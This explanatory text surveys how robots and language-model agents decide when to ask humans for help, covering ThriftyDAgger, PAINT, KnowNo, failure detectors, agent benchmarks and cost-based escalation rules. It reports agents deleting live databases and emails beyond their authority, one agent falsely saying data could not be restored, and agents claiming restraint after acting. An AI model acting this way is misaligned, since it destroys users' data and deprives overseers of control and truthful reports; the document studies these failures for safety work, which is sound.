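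Two features of ReF-HIL reduce the damage from a late rescue. First, the system lowers its estimates for up to ten of the robot's actions before an intervention, or about one second. This helps if the operator reacts within that time, but not if the decisive error came much earlier. Second, the operator can mark a situation as unrecoverable. The system then values it as if the robot would never succeed and would receive a small penalty at every further step. This teaches the robot directly that a state is a trap, but only after the robot has reached it, and only if the operator recognises it.

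Frequent intervention also makes it harder to tell how well a robot works alone. In the HIL-SERL experiments, operators often stepped in to help the HG-DAgger robots, so the robots' success rates during training probably overstated their ability. If an operator prevents every error, the robot can't practise recovering. Luo, Xu and colleagues attribute some of their robots' resilience to unsupervised practice. When someone forced a gripper open during a task, for example, the robot picked up the part again and continued.

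### Does the robot come to rely on rescue?

Most of the robots that learned from both corrections and rewards needed less help as training went on. In the HIL-SERL experiments, the share of steps under human control fell to zero, and the final tests allowed no interventions. In a single run on the cable task, the ReF-HIL robot reached 90% success without help after about 70 minutes. A version that received a constant penalty for departing from the learned human-like action reached only 45%, and people still controlled 11.3% of its steps. This suggests that too much imitation can make a robot need help for longer.

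These tests measure reliance in tasks where a failure uses up one attempt. But when the overseer always prevents a dangerous situation, the robot never finds out what would have happened. For example, the owner might catch the cleaning robot at the top stair every time and turn it round. Ordinary Sarsa treats the owner as part of the house, so the robot may learn that driving towards the edge is a safe way to turn, and then fall the first time the owner is out. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent should not learn to rely on an overseer who will be absent after training.

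Q-learning does not assume that the owner will step in, but it has no evidence about the fall, since nobody has let it happen. The owner can supply that evidence by penalising the attempt, as Saunders and colleagues did, or by leaving a trained Blocker in place permanently. Removing the overseer would show whether the robot has learned to avoid the edge, but if it has not, it will fall during the test.

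## How does a robot know when to call for help?

If the owner stops watching the cleaning robot, it has to call for help on its own. It needs a rule for deciding whether to act or ask, based on something it can compute. In theory, the rule can use the distance to the nearest stored answer. Practical systems mostly use other signals, such as the robot's value estimates, disagreement between several networks, or the number of options that still look plausible.

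### When all actions look equally good

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, combined trial and error with lessons from a teacher. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways in which Clouse's learner decides when to ask. It can spread its requests evenly over the whole of training, or it can ask whenever

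highest Q − lowest Q < c,

where Q is the estimated long-run value of each action and c is a constant that the designer chooses. An untrained learner has about the same estimate for every action, so it has no reason to prefer one.

But the estimates can also be close together when the robot knows exactly what to do. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from the exit of a maze, the exit is worth 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.99. A step in the right direction leaves 19 more steps and is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826. A step in the wrong direction leaves 21, because the robot can turn round, and is worth about 0.810. The gap is smaller than c = 0.05, so the robot would ask for directions even if it knew the maze perfectly. García and Fernández conclude that the gap is not a stable measure of confidence in such places.

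The rule can also keep the robot from asking when it should. If the robot on the landing values crossing the rug at 0.9 and turning back at 0.5, the gap is wide and the robot does not ask, even if it wrongly believes the rug lies on solid floor. The gap measures how much the choice seems to matter, not how much evidence the robot has.

### Disagreement, novelty and risk

A robot can estimate roughly how well its demonstrations cover a situation by training several neural networks instead of one, each on a different random sample of the same demonstrations. The networks learn nearly the same behaviour where demonstrations are plentiful, but they may disagree where there are none. For example, five networks might propose speeds of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm/s on ordinary floor, a variance of 0.4. At an unfamiliar doorway, they might propose 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 cm/s. The average is still 10, but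 the variance is now 35.6, so the robot asks for help.

Hoque and colleagues took this measure from an earlier system, EnsembleDAgger, and call it novelty. They argue that novelty alone is not enough, because some familiar situations leave little room for error. A robot may have driven along the top stair hundreds of times and still be bad at it. Their system, ThriftyDAgger, therefore also trains a network to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current state, with later success counting for less. Risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot asks for help when either novelty or risk is above its threshold.

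The thresholds depend on how often the person is willing to be asked for help. If that is 1% of steps, the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. In a simulated test, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. This method saves the designer a lot of tuning, but it makes the amount of danger the robot accepts depend on the person's availability. The riskiest 1% of states might start at a 5% chance of failure in an easy house but at 60% in a difficult one, where the robot would go ahead at 59% without asking.

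The robots had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each started with 30 demonstrations, and all but the first in the table then practised for 10,000 steps with a person available to help. The last two columns cover a further test in which the trained robots could still get help.

| Method | What triggers help | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
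| Demonstrations only | – | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the person's action | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 4.0 |
| LazyDAgger | The same, with longer handovers | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 1.7 |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.2 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Risk | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Novelty | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.4 |
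| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.4 |

With both signals, the robot learned more than it did with HG-DAgger, in which a person chooses when to step in. But the budget limits how often the robot asks for help, not how long the person stays in control each time. ThriftyDAgger returns control to the robot only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median for past states. As a result, people performed about 42% of the actions in successful training attempts, compared with 17% with HG-DAgger.

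Hoque and colleagues also had a real surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 when it could ask for help, which it did an average of 0.4 times per attempt. With HG-DAgger, the robot succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

### Finding the point of no return

Another approach is to train a detector of irreversible states directly. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as irreversible if the robot cannot recover from it by itself, though a person can still reset the scene. The paper's system, PAINT, trains a network to estimate the probability that the current state is reversible, and the robot calls for a reset when this estimate falls below 0.5. Whenever the robot enters an irreversible state, it also receives a reward lower than any the task can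 give, so it learns to avoid such states as well as report them.

The network needs examples that a person has labelled, but the person doesn't have to label every step. A robot that has fallen down the stairs stays there until someone fetches it, so each run has a reversible part, sometimes followed by an irreversible part. The person only has to find the boundary. Suppose the robot fell at step 700 of a 1,000-step run. The person looks at step 500, where the robot is still upstairs, so the fall came later. At step 750 it is at the bottom, so the fall came earlier. At step 625 it is still upstairs. Each check halves the remaining range, so about ten checks are enough to label all 1,000 steps. A run of a million steps would need about 20.

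Xie and colleagues tested PAINT in four simulated settings:

| Task | Irreversible mistake | Labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | At fixed intervals |
| Moving a mug on a table | Dropping it out of reach | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at changing speeds | Flipping over | 8,748 | About 750 |

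In the maze, the labels covered 200,000 states. On the mug and peg tasks, the robot called for help about once every 25,000 steps. Two other systems that also decided when to call needed far more resets. One of them, the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues, learns reversibility from the order of events, without human labels. On the running task, a version that received a label at every step, three million in all, needed about as many resets as PAINT.

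A robot using PAINT, however, calls for rescue rather than advice. It calls once its network classifies it as already stuck, which helps if the owner can carry it back upstairs but not if the fall has destroyed it. The network also has to learn from real examples of being stuck. In the maze, the robot moved at random after detecting a trap, which improved learning by producing a larger and more varied set of examples.

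### Asking when more than one option remains

All these rules need a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one so that the robot makes the right choice at a rate the user specifies. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that use a large language model to plan. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and reads the probability the model gives to each. It then discards the options whose probability is too low. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help.

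Suppose the cleaning robot plans in this way, and its owner wants it to choose correctly at least 80% of the time. The owner first collects ten past instructions and marks the right option for each. The score of an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model did badly. In order, the ten scores are

0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.28, 0.37, 0.49, 0.70, 0.88.

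With N examples and a permitted error rate ε, the method picks the score at position (N + 1) · (1 − ε), rounded up. Here, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so it picks the ninth score, 0.70. From now on, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Suppose a robot keeps only the options its model scores at 0.30 or higher. If the owner says "clean the rug" and the model scores the hall rug at 0.48, the landing rug at 0.36 and everything else much lower, two options remain, so the robot asks which rug the owner means. If one option scores 0.91, the robot goes ahead with it. If no option reaches 0.30, the robot also asks.

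The robot discards the right option only if its score is above 0.70. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the ten examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order. It exceeds the ninth of the old scores only if it takes one of the last two places, which has a probability of 2/11, or about 18%. Otherwise the right option remains, and either the robot takes it or the owner picks it. This argument holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but with a worse model the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

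Stricter targets need more examples. A permitted error rate of 5% requires at least 19, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999. With fewer, the method must keep every option, so the robot always asks. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took 1.5 hours to label for single decisions and about 4 hours for longer plans. In a longer plan, one choice affects the next, so they scored each example by the step where the model was least confident.

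KnowNo was tested on two real robots. The first, a robot arm, sorted toy food according to preferences that it knew only in part. Its target success rate was 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, and asked for help at 58% of steps. The second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen, had to handle requests such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one of the two bowls was metal. With a target of 85%, it chose correctly in 87% of cases, compared with 62% without help, and asked for help in 67%. With an older language model, tested without the robot, the system still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

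### What the guarantee leaves open

Like the miss limit for safety filters, the promised rate is an average. If few instructions involve the stairs, the robot could get all of those wrong and still reach its target. The guarantee covers only the choice of the next step. The kitchen robot chose correctly in 87% of cases but finished the task in 76%, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right choice. Ren and colleagues also assume that the model's text input mentions every relevant object and that the person answers correctly.

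The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change, because the ranking argument requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples. If the robot moves to a house where the model gives the right option less than 0.30 half the time, the robot will leave out the right option that often. It may not ask for help more often, because when the model gives 0.95 to a wrong option, only that option remains.

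Many newer alarms use conformal prediction to limit a different error, the false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm during a successful run under familiar conditions. The detector in *FailureSpot* (2026), which tries to find the moment when a failure begins, also gets its threshold from successful runs. This limits needless calls to the person but not missed failures, so even an alarm that never went off would meet the condition.

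### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

KnowNo's rule needs a short list of options, so it does not directly apply to a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses π0-FAST, which produces each movement as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces text. The method computes four measures of uncertainty for each token, such as how widely the model's probability is spread across possible tokens. A small second network then processes the whole string and predicts whether the robot should ask for help.

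On a real arm in a toy kitchen, under familiar conditions, this network caught 78% of the steps at which a human labeller thought the robot needed help, and 80% of its calls were justified. A conformal threshold on the average uncertainty, set to miss at most 20% of such steps, met that target by catching 82%, but it called for help far too often, and only 32% of its calls were justified.

The labels also affected how often and how early the network called for help. A network trained on step-by-step labels called, on average, about seven times in a failed run and 0.7 times in a successful one. A network trained only on which runs failed called 1.6 times in a failed run and 0.1 times in a successful one. Its first call in a failed run also came later, at about the eighth step instead of the sixth. Karli and colleagues measured when the robot would call, but not whether help would then have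 saved the task.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole cycle of asking for and receiving help, though only in simulation and with a trained expert policy in place of a person. The robot looks up relevant demonstrations stored in memory before it acts. A small network predicts how far the robot's next action will be from the expert's, and the robot asks for help if the predicted difference is above a threshold. Hoque and colleagues had criticised this kind of signal because a large difference is harmless when the arm is moving through empty space, while a small one can ruin a grasp. Liu and colleagues respond by setting the threshold according to how often whole tasks fail.

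The researchers run the robot with each candidate threshold and count the failures. Suppose there are ten candidates, 100 runs for each, and a permitted failure rate of 20%. To keep the chance of approving any bad threshold below 10%, the test for each candidate can have at most a 1% chance of approving a bad one. If a threshold's true failure rate were 20%, the probability of ten or fewer failures would be about 0.6%, and that of 11 or fewer about 1.3%. A threshold therefore passes only if it produces at most ten failures. The researchers then choose the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help. Unlike KnowNo, this method gives a guarantee about finished tasks, but in this example it takes 1,000 practice runs, some of which end in failure.

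These are the average results for π0-FAST on four sets of simulated tasks:

| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the camera image is unlike the stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the model spreads its probability over many actions | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| When the predicted difference from the expert is large | 72.0% | 49.0% |

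Most of the gain came from choosing the right moments to ask, since random requests at the same rate added only 2.7 points. Of the three signals, distance between images is the closest to the rule in the theory, but it performed worst. Two other models gained about 11 points each while asking for help at 21% and 33% of their decisions. The robots reached their targets in 11 of 12 settings, but the targets were only between 35% and 80%. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST asked for help at two thirds of its decisions and still failed 57% of the time.

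The robot can add the expert's answers to its memory. Over several rounds, adding them made the robot succeed more often and ask for help less often. It also changed the robot's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues had to use fresh practice runs to choose a new threshold after every round.

### The unfamiliar cases

All these detectors learn from situations the robot has already met, so they are least reliable in unfamiliar ones, where the robot most needs them. Hoque and colleagues write that a learned estimate of risk is reliable only near the states it was trained on, so they also check novelty. But the novelty measure is also learned, and the networks can all be wrong in the same way. Xie and colleagues warn that if a robot meets a kind of trap only late in training, the detector may mistake it for a reversible state, and the robot then calls for help much too late.

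*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a real robot arm. It tested the detector from *SAFE* (2025), which predicts failure from a model's internal signals and had worked on tasks it was not trained on, after changing the objects, the lighting, the clutter and the robot's starting position. The detector was graded by its F1 score, which is high only if it catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. With the model π0, the detector scored 0.41. An alarm that went off in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the detector scored 0.75 and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77.

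Rajaprakash and colleagues improved the detector by adding runs with extra objects, altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. The scores rose to 0.54 and 0.81, but the constant alarm still did better with π0. Karli and colleagues also found that their detectors got worse when objects moved or new ones appeared. But networks trained on the real arm with step-by-step labels still predicted failures well in a simulator with different tasks. This suggests that some signs of trouble carry over from one setting to another, at least when the model itself is uncertain.

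A model that is confidently wrong gives no sign that it needs help. Adding altered runs can help, but only for changes that somebody has thought of. For example, the cleaning robot's owner would have to think of a rug hanging over the top stair before preparing the robot for it.

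## Do language-model agents ask before doing something they cannot undo?

In tests, language-model agents often act without asking, even when asking is easy and the action is irreversible. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions on a computer, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. It can predict a command's effect with high confidence and still be wrong about whether its user wants that effect.

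### Facts and permission

A language-model agent starts with broad knowledge from its training text. It knows, for example, what deleting a database does without having to try it. But it cannot learn from that text which of two databases in a particular company holds the customers' records.

The danger often comes from unclear permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow this instruction. The same instruction does not clearly permit the agent to delete the image permanently, even though the agent is able to do so.

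Pochampally therefore separates asking for a fact from asking for permission. If the user wants "the final report" archived and two files have that name, the agent doesn't know which one the user means. An agent about to permanently delete a file may know everything about it and still need permission. Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. This method helps an agent choose between readings of an instruction, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether the user would approve.

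Ordinary computer use also has no reset, so a message stays sent.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr says its team had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to stop changing code. The team had also not realised that the agent's test version of the app used the same database as the live one.

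The agent then reported that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it by hand (Fortune, 2025). A user who trusted the agent's report might not have tried.

A developer who writes as alexeyondata described a similar loss from February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The developer used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers and databases according to a stored list of what exists. The list was missing after the developer switched to a new computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates of everything. The developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove only the duplicates.

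While the agent worked, the developer gave it an archive containing the old list, which covered a live platform for online courses. The agent replaced the current list with the old one. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be cleaner than removing items one by one. The developer thought this seemed logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and every backup the developer could see. Amazon, the hosting provider, found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

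Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live system for a test system and destroyed its database. Backups saved only part of the data, and the rest was permanently lost.

People publish accounts like these because something went wrong, so the accounts do not show how often agents make such mistakes. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure that.

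### Does irreversibility change the decision?

DelegationBench, which Pochampally released in October 2026, has 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 decisions.

The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one of four features, with 12 pairs for each: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether other people will see the result. Suppose a model moves a thumbnail to the Trash in all five trials of one scenario but permanently deletes it in only two of five trials of the other. Its rate of acting drops from 100% to 40%, so the effect for that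 pair is 60 percentage points.

Models acted less often when the action was irreversible, by an average of 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. No model acted more often on the irreversible version of any pair, but for every model, irreversibility made no difference in at least three of the 12 pairs.

The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user had asked for something narrower, the rate at which they acted fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and visibility to other people had almost no effect. Whether the models act seems to depend mainly on whether the instruction covers the action, and only then on what happens if it goes wrong.

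The size of these effects is uncertain. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41.7 to 12 points, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 65 to 100. The study also tested each feature in only three families of scenarios, so other situations might give different results.

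There is also no firm standard for when a model should ask. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. All three agreed on 79, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on the other seven. When the user had not requested the action, most of the students would still have acted in 8 of 12 cases, while the models almost never did.

Agreement with the students can also be misleading. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain phrases and risky words and acts if it finds none. It matched the students' majority in 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did, but changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Rewording the question also changed how often models acted. Across five equivalent formats, the rate shifted by up to 52.5 percentage points for one model, but only 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

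### Judging an action and taking it

All these results come from models judging actions that someone else had proposed. Pochampally also had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios themselves, using simulated tools. The models could ask the user a question instead of acting, but nothing in the task mentioned permission. The table shows how often each model asked in the two settings, next to its average response to irreversibility.

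| Model | Drop in acting when the action is irreversible | Asks for permission when judging | Asks the user when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.3 points | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.3 points | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0 points | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7 points | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.0 points | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 36.7 points | 40.0% | 6.7% |
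| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.7 points | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 points | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.7 points | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.7 points | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it only had to judge. The two Gemini models looked the most cautious as judges but rarely asked as agents. The five models that responded most to irreversibility also asked most often when acting. A model's response to irreversibility may therefore predict how it acts better than its general caution as a judge does, but ten models from a handful of companies are too few to establish a rule.

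The experiment does not show what caused the drop, because the two settings differ in several ways. An agent that chooses its own action may choose a milder one that needs no permission. Milder choices probably account for only part of the drop, since the models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs, and two reviewers estimated that about 95% of those calls carried out the scenario's intended action.

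### Noticing too late

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop before causing damage, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that gives it a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as stopping. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

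The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but stopped in only 59.1% of those that called for stopping. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect about 48% of pairs to be right (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average. Skill at a task therefore seems to help very little, if at all, in recognising when not to do it. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

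In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the traveller without a seat. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the warning sign in a tool's output.

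In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the critical action or delivered the result but claimed to have held back. On tasks that change something, this happened in 10.1% of such runs with GPT-5.1 and 8.6% with GPT-5.2. A user who trusts the claim has no reason to check for damage while it can still be repaired.

The models refused or asked about as often when acting would have changed something (63.0% of cases) as when the task required only a report (62.0%). Irreversibility did matter in DelegationBench, but the results don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues compared different tasks rather than two versions of the same one, and many changes are reversible. Their agents also had to act, and Pochampally's models asked least when they had to act.

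### Going beyond the task

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They turned 44 real cases into tasks and added variations, for a total of 286 tasks. For each task, they listed the actions that would exceed the user's instruction. The agent could always finish the task without these actions, but nothing prevented it from taking them. If the agent asked, a simulated user answered, and refused permission for anything on the list.

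The benchmark, AuthorizationBench, covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort, each in three kinds of agent software. The agent did something on the list in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made little overall difference (19.1% against 19.3%).

In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions or forged an approval (17.6%). Everyday pressure included an urgent item next to the one in the task, or an approved procedure with more steps than a shortcut. In another 91 pairs, the rate was 17.9% when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

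Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of these runs and in 21.6% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that asking caused the difference, because the agents or tasks that prompt questions may also lead to more careful behaviour. Even if asking explained the whole difference, agents that asked in every run would still overstep in about one run in seven, because asking about one action does not prevent an agent from taking another.

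Some of the actions the benchmark forbids are trivial, so it does not specifically measure irreversible mistakes. Its runs last only about five minutes, while Replit's agent had been working for days.

### Confirmation rules

A user can remove much of the doubt about when to ask by writing down which actions need approval. Pochampally gave three models written rules that settled each case. The models' accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. They never attempted an unauthorised action at 17 decision points adapted from a customer service test.

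These tests were short, and an agent may stop following a rule during a long task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the much larger real inbox, the software apparently lost the rule when it condensed the material to fit the model's memory, and the agent started deleting emails. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

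Software outside the model can enforce the rule more reliably by holding every deletion until a person approves it. But that person has to understand what the deletion will affect. The Terraform agent announced its plan, and the developer let it proceed because neither had noticed that the plan now included the live platform. The developer now reads each plan and runs the commands manually. This takes time, and people who have to confirm too many harmless steps may start approving them without reading.

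Whether an agent acts after getting a reply also depends on what it asked. Whenever an agent in DelegationBench ended with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing, because a yes did not tell them what they needed to know. A confirmation button therefore works for requests for permission but can't supply missing facts.

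### Undo and backups

A designer can also make the mistake reversible. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the hosting company. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted the data immediately and made the backups appear to be gone too.

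Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. The delay makes a mistake recoverable, as the classical guarantees assume, even if the agent is confidently wrong and nobody is watching at the time. Someone still has to notice the loss within two days.

Backups help only if the command that deletes the data cannot also delete the backups. The developer who lost the course platform now keeps copies that Terraform does not control. Every night, a program also restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the backup is usable.

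Neither a delay nor a separate backup can take back a sent email, and a payment or a leaked password may be just as irreversible. For such actions, the safeguard has to come before the agent acts. The incidents show which failures a delay or a separate backup would have made harmless, but nobody has measured how many losses these methods prevent in practice.

### Narrower permissions

Restricting an agent's access limits what it can delete. At PocketOS, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design did not make the right choice obvious. After the SaaStr incident, Replit introduced separate databases for development and live use and restricted its agent to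 the development database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the two databases run on different infrastructure.

Some permissions depend on who is asking. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which an agent should carry out a request in one scenario and refuse the same request in the other. Without information about who had given the instruction or what the user was allowed to do, models handled both scenarios correctly in only 5.8% of pairs. Labelling the source of each tool result and listing the user's permissions raised this to 49%, but the models still failed on 37% of authorised requests. Siu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model should check authorisation.

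Such checks cannot settle every case. An agent that tidies a folder must be able to delete files, so it can also delete the wrong one. It still has to judge whether a particular file matters to the user, or ask the user.

### Training agents to ask

Training might improve that judgement. In AgentAbstain, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping from one generation to the next, by 13 and 22 points respectively. GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. Better general ability is evidently not enough to improve stopping, but we cannot tell from this comparison which changes in training made the difference.

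Rewarding an agent for every question would teach it to ask about everything. Paired tasks avoid this because the agent has to act in one version and stop in the other. Liu and colleagues created their pairs as a test, with software that can generate more, and they argue that developers should train for restraint as a separate goal. They did not train a model this way, so we don't yet know how well the method would carry over to real work. Developers would also have to test the trained model as an agent with tools, since a model can learn to give cautious answers about an action and still take it without asking.

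## How much human attention does safety cost, and how should it be spent?

An agent that asks about everything is safe only as long as somebody reads the questions. Plaut and colleagues proved how often their agent asks, which can be at half of all steps, but they did not account for the time each question takes. A person could spend that time on other work or on another agent's question, so a designer has to decide which questions are worth asking.

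### The break-even rule

Suppose an office agent is about to pay an invoice, and a wrong payment would cost the company $500. Asking an employee takes a few minutes and costs $5. If the payment is wrong with probability p, acting without asking costs 500 · p dollars on average, so the agent should ask when

p · 500 > 5,

which means when p is above 1%. At a risk of 0.4%, acting costs $2 on average and the question isn't worth its price. At 3%, acting costs $15, so the agent should ask. In general, the agent should ask when p is above c/L, where c is the cost of a question and L is the cost of an error.

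*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of p are accurate. The paper states the threshold as a probability of being right, 1 − c/L, which is 99% for the invoice.

The rule assumes that the employee always answers correctly, an assumption Shaikh (2026) drops in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. Shaikh's helper is a larger language model that takes over from a smaller one, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. If the helper is right with probability q, asking costs c + (1 − q) · L on average, so the agent should ask only when p is above c/L + (1 − q). With an employee who is right 98% of the time, a question about the invoice costs $15 on average, and the threshold rises from 1% to 3%.

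An answer is also worth more than the rule suggests if the agent can reuse it. If one $5 answer settles ten similar invoices, it costs 50 cents per invoice, and the threshold falls to 0.1%. A learning agent should therefore ask more often at the start than the rule for a single decision implies.

### Where the rule breaks down

Asking a needless question about the invoice wastes at most $5, but failing to ask a necessary one can waste up to $495. Suppose the agent estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%. It pays the invoice without asking and loses $25 on average, when asking would have cost $5. If it estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 0.5%, it spends $5 on asking, when paying without asking would have lost $2.50 on average.

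For a single decision, an estimate that is too low by δ adds at most δ · L to the loss, and the worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh proves a related bound for a sequence of decisions and concludes that better estimates help more than a cleverer rule for using them.

The larger the possible loss, the more accurate the estimate has to be. Suppose the agent could destroy records worth $50 million. The threshold for asking is then 1 in 10 million, and an estimate that is too low by a tenth of a percentage point can cost $50,000 per decision. Confirming by testing that mistakes are rarer than that threshold would take about 30 million trials without a mistake. If the loss has no limit, the threshold is zero, and the agent has to ask whenever it cannot rule out a mistake.

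Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.9% risk, which is just below the threshold. If every mistake costs $500, acting costs $4,500 on average and asking every time costs $5,000, so the rule works well. But if a single mistake would close the company, the company's chance of surviving all 1,000 actions is about 1 in 8,400. L would have to include everything the company could have earned later, which would make the agent ask far more often.

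Delayed deletion and separate backups ease these problems by lowering L from the value of the records to the cost of restoring them. A moderate error in the estimate then matters little.

### Do language models weigh the costs?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight language models trade off making errors against asking a person. The models had to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. For each case, the model received a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person.

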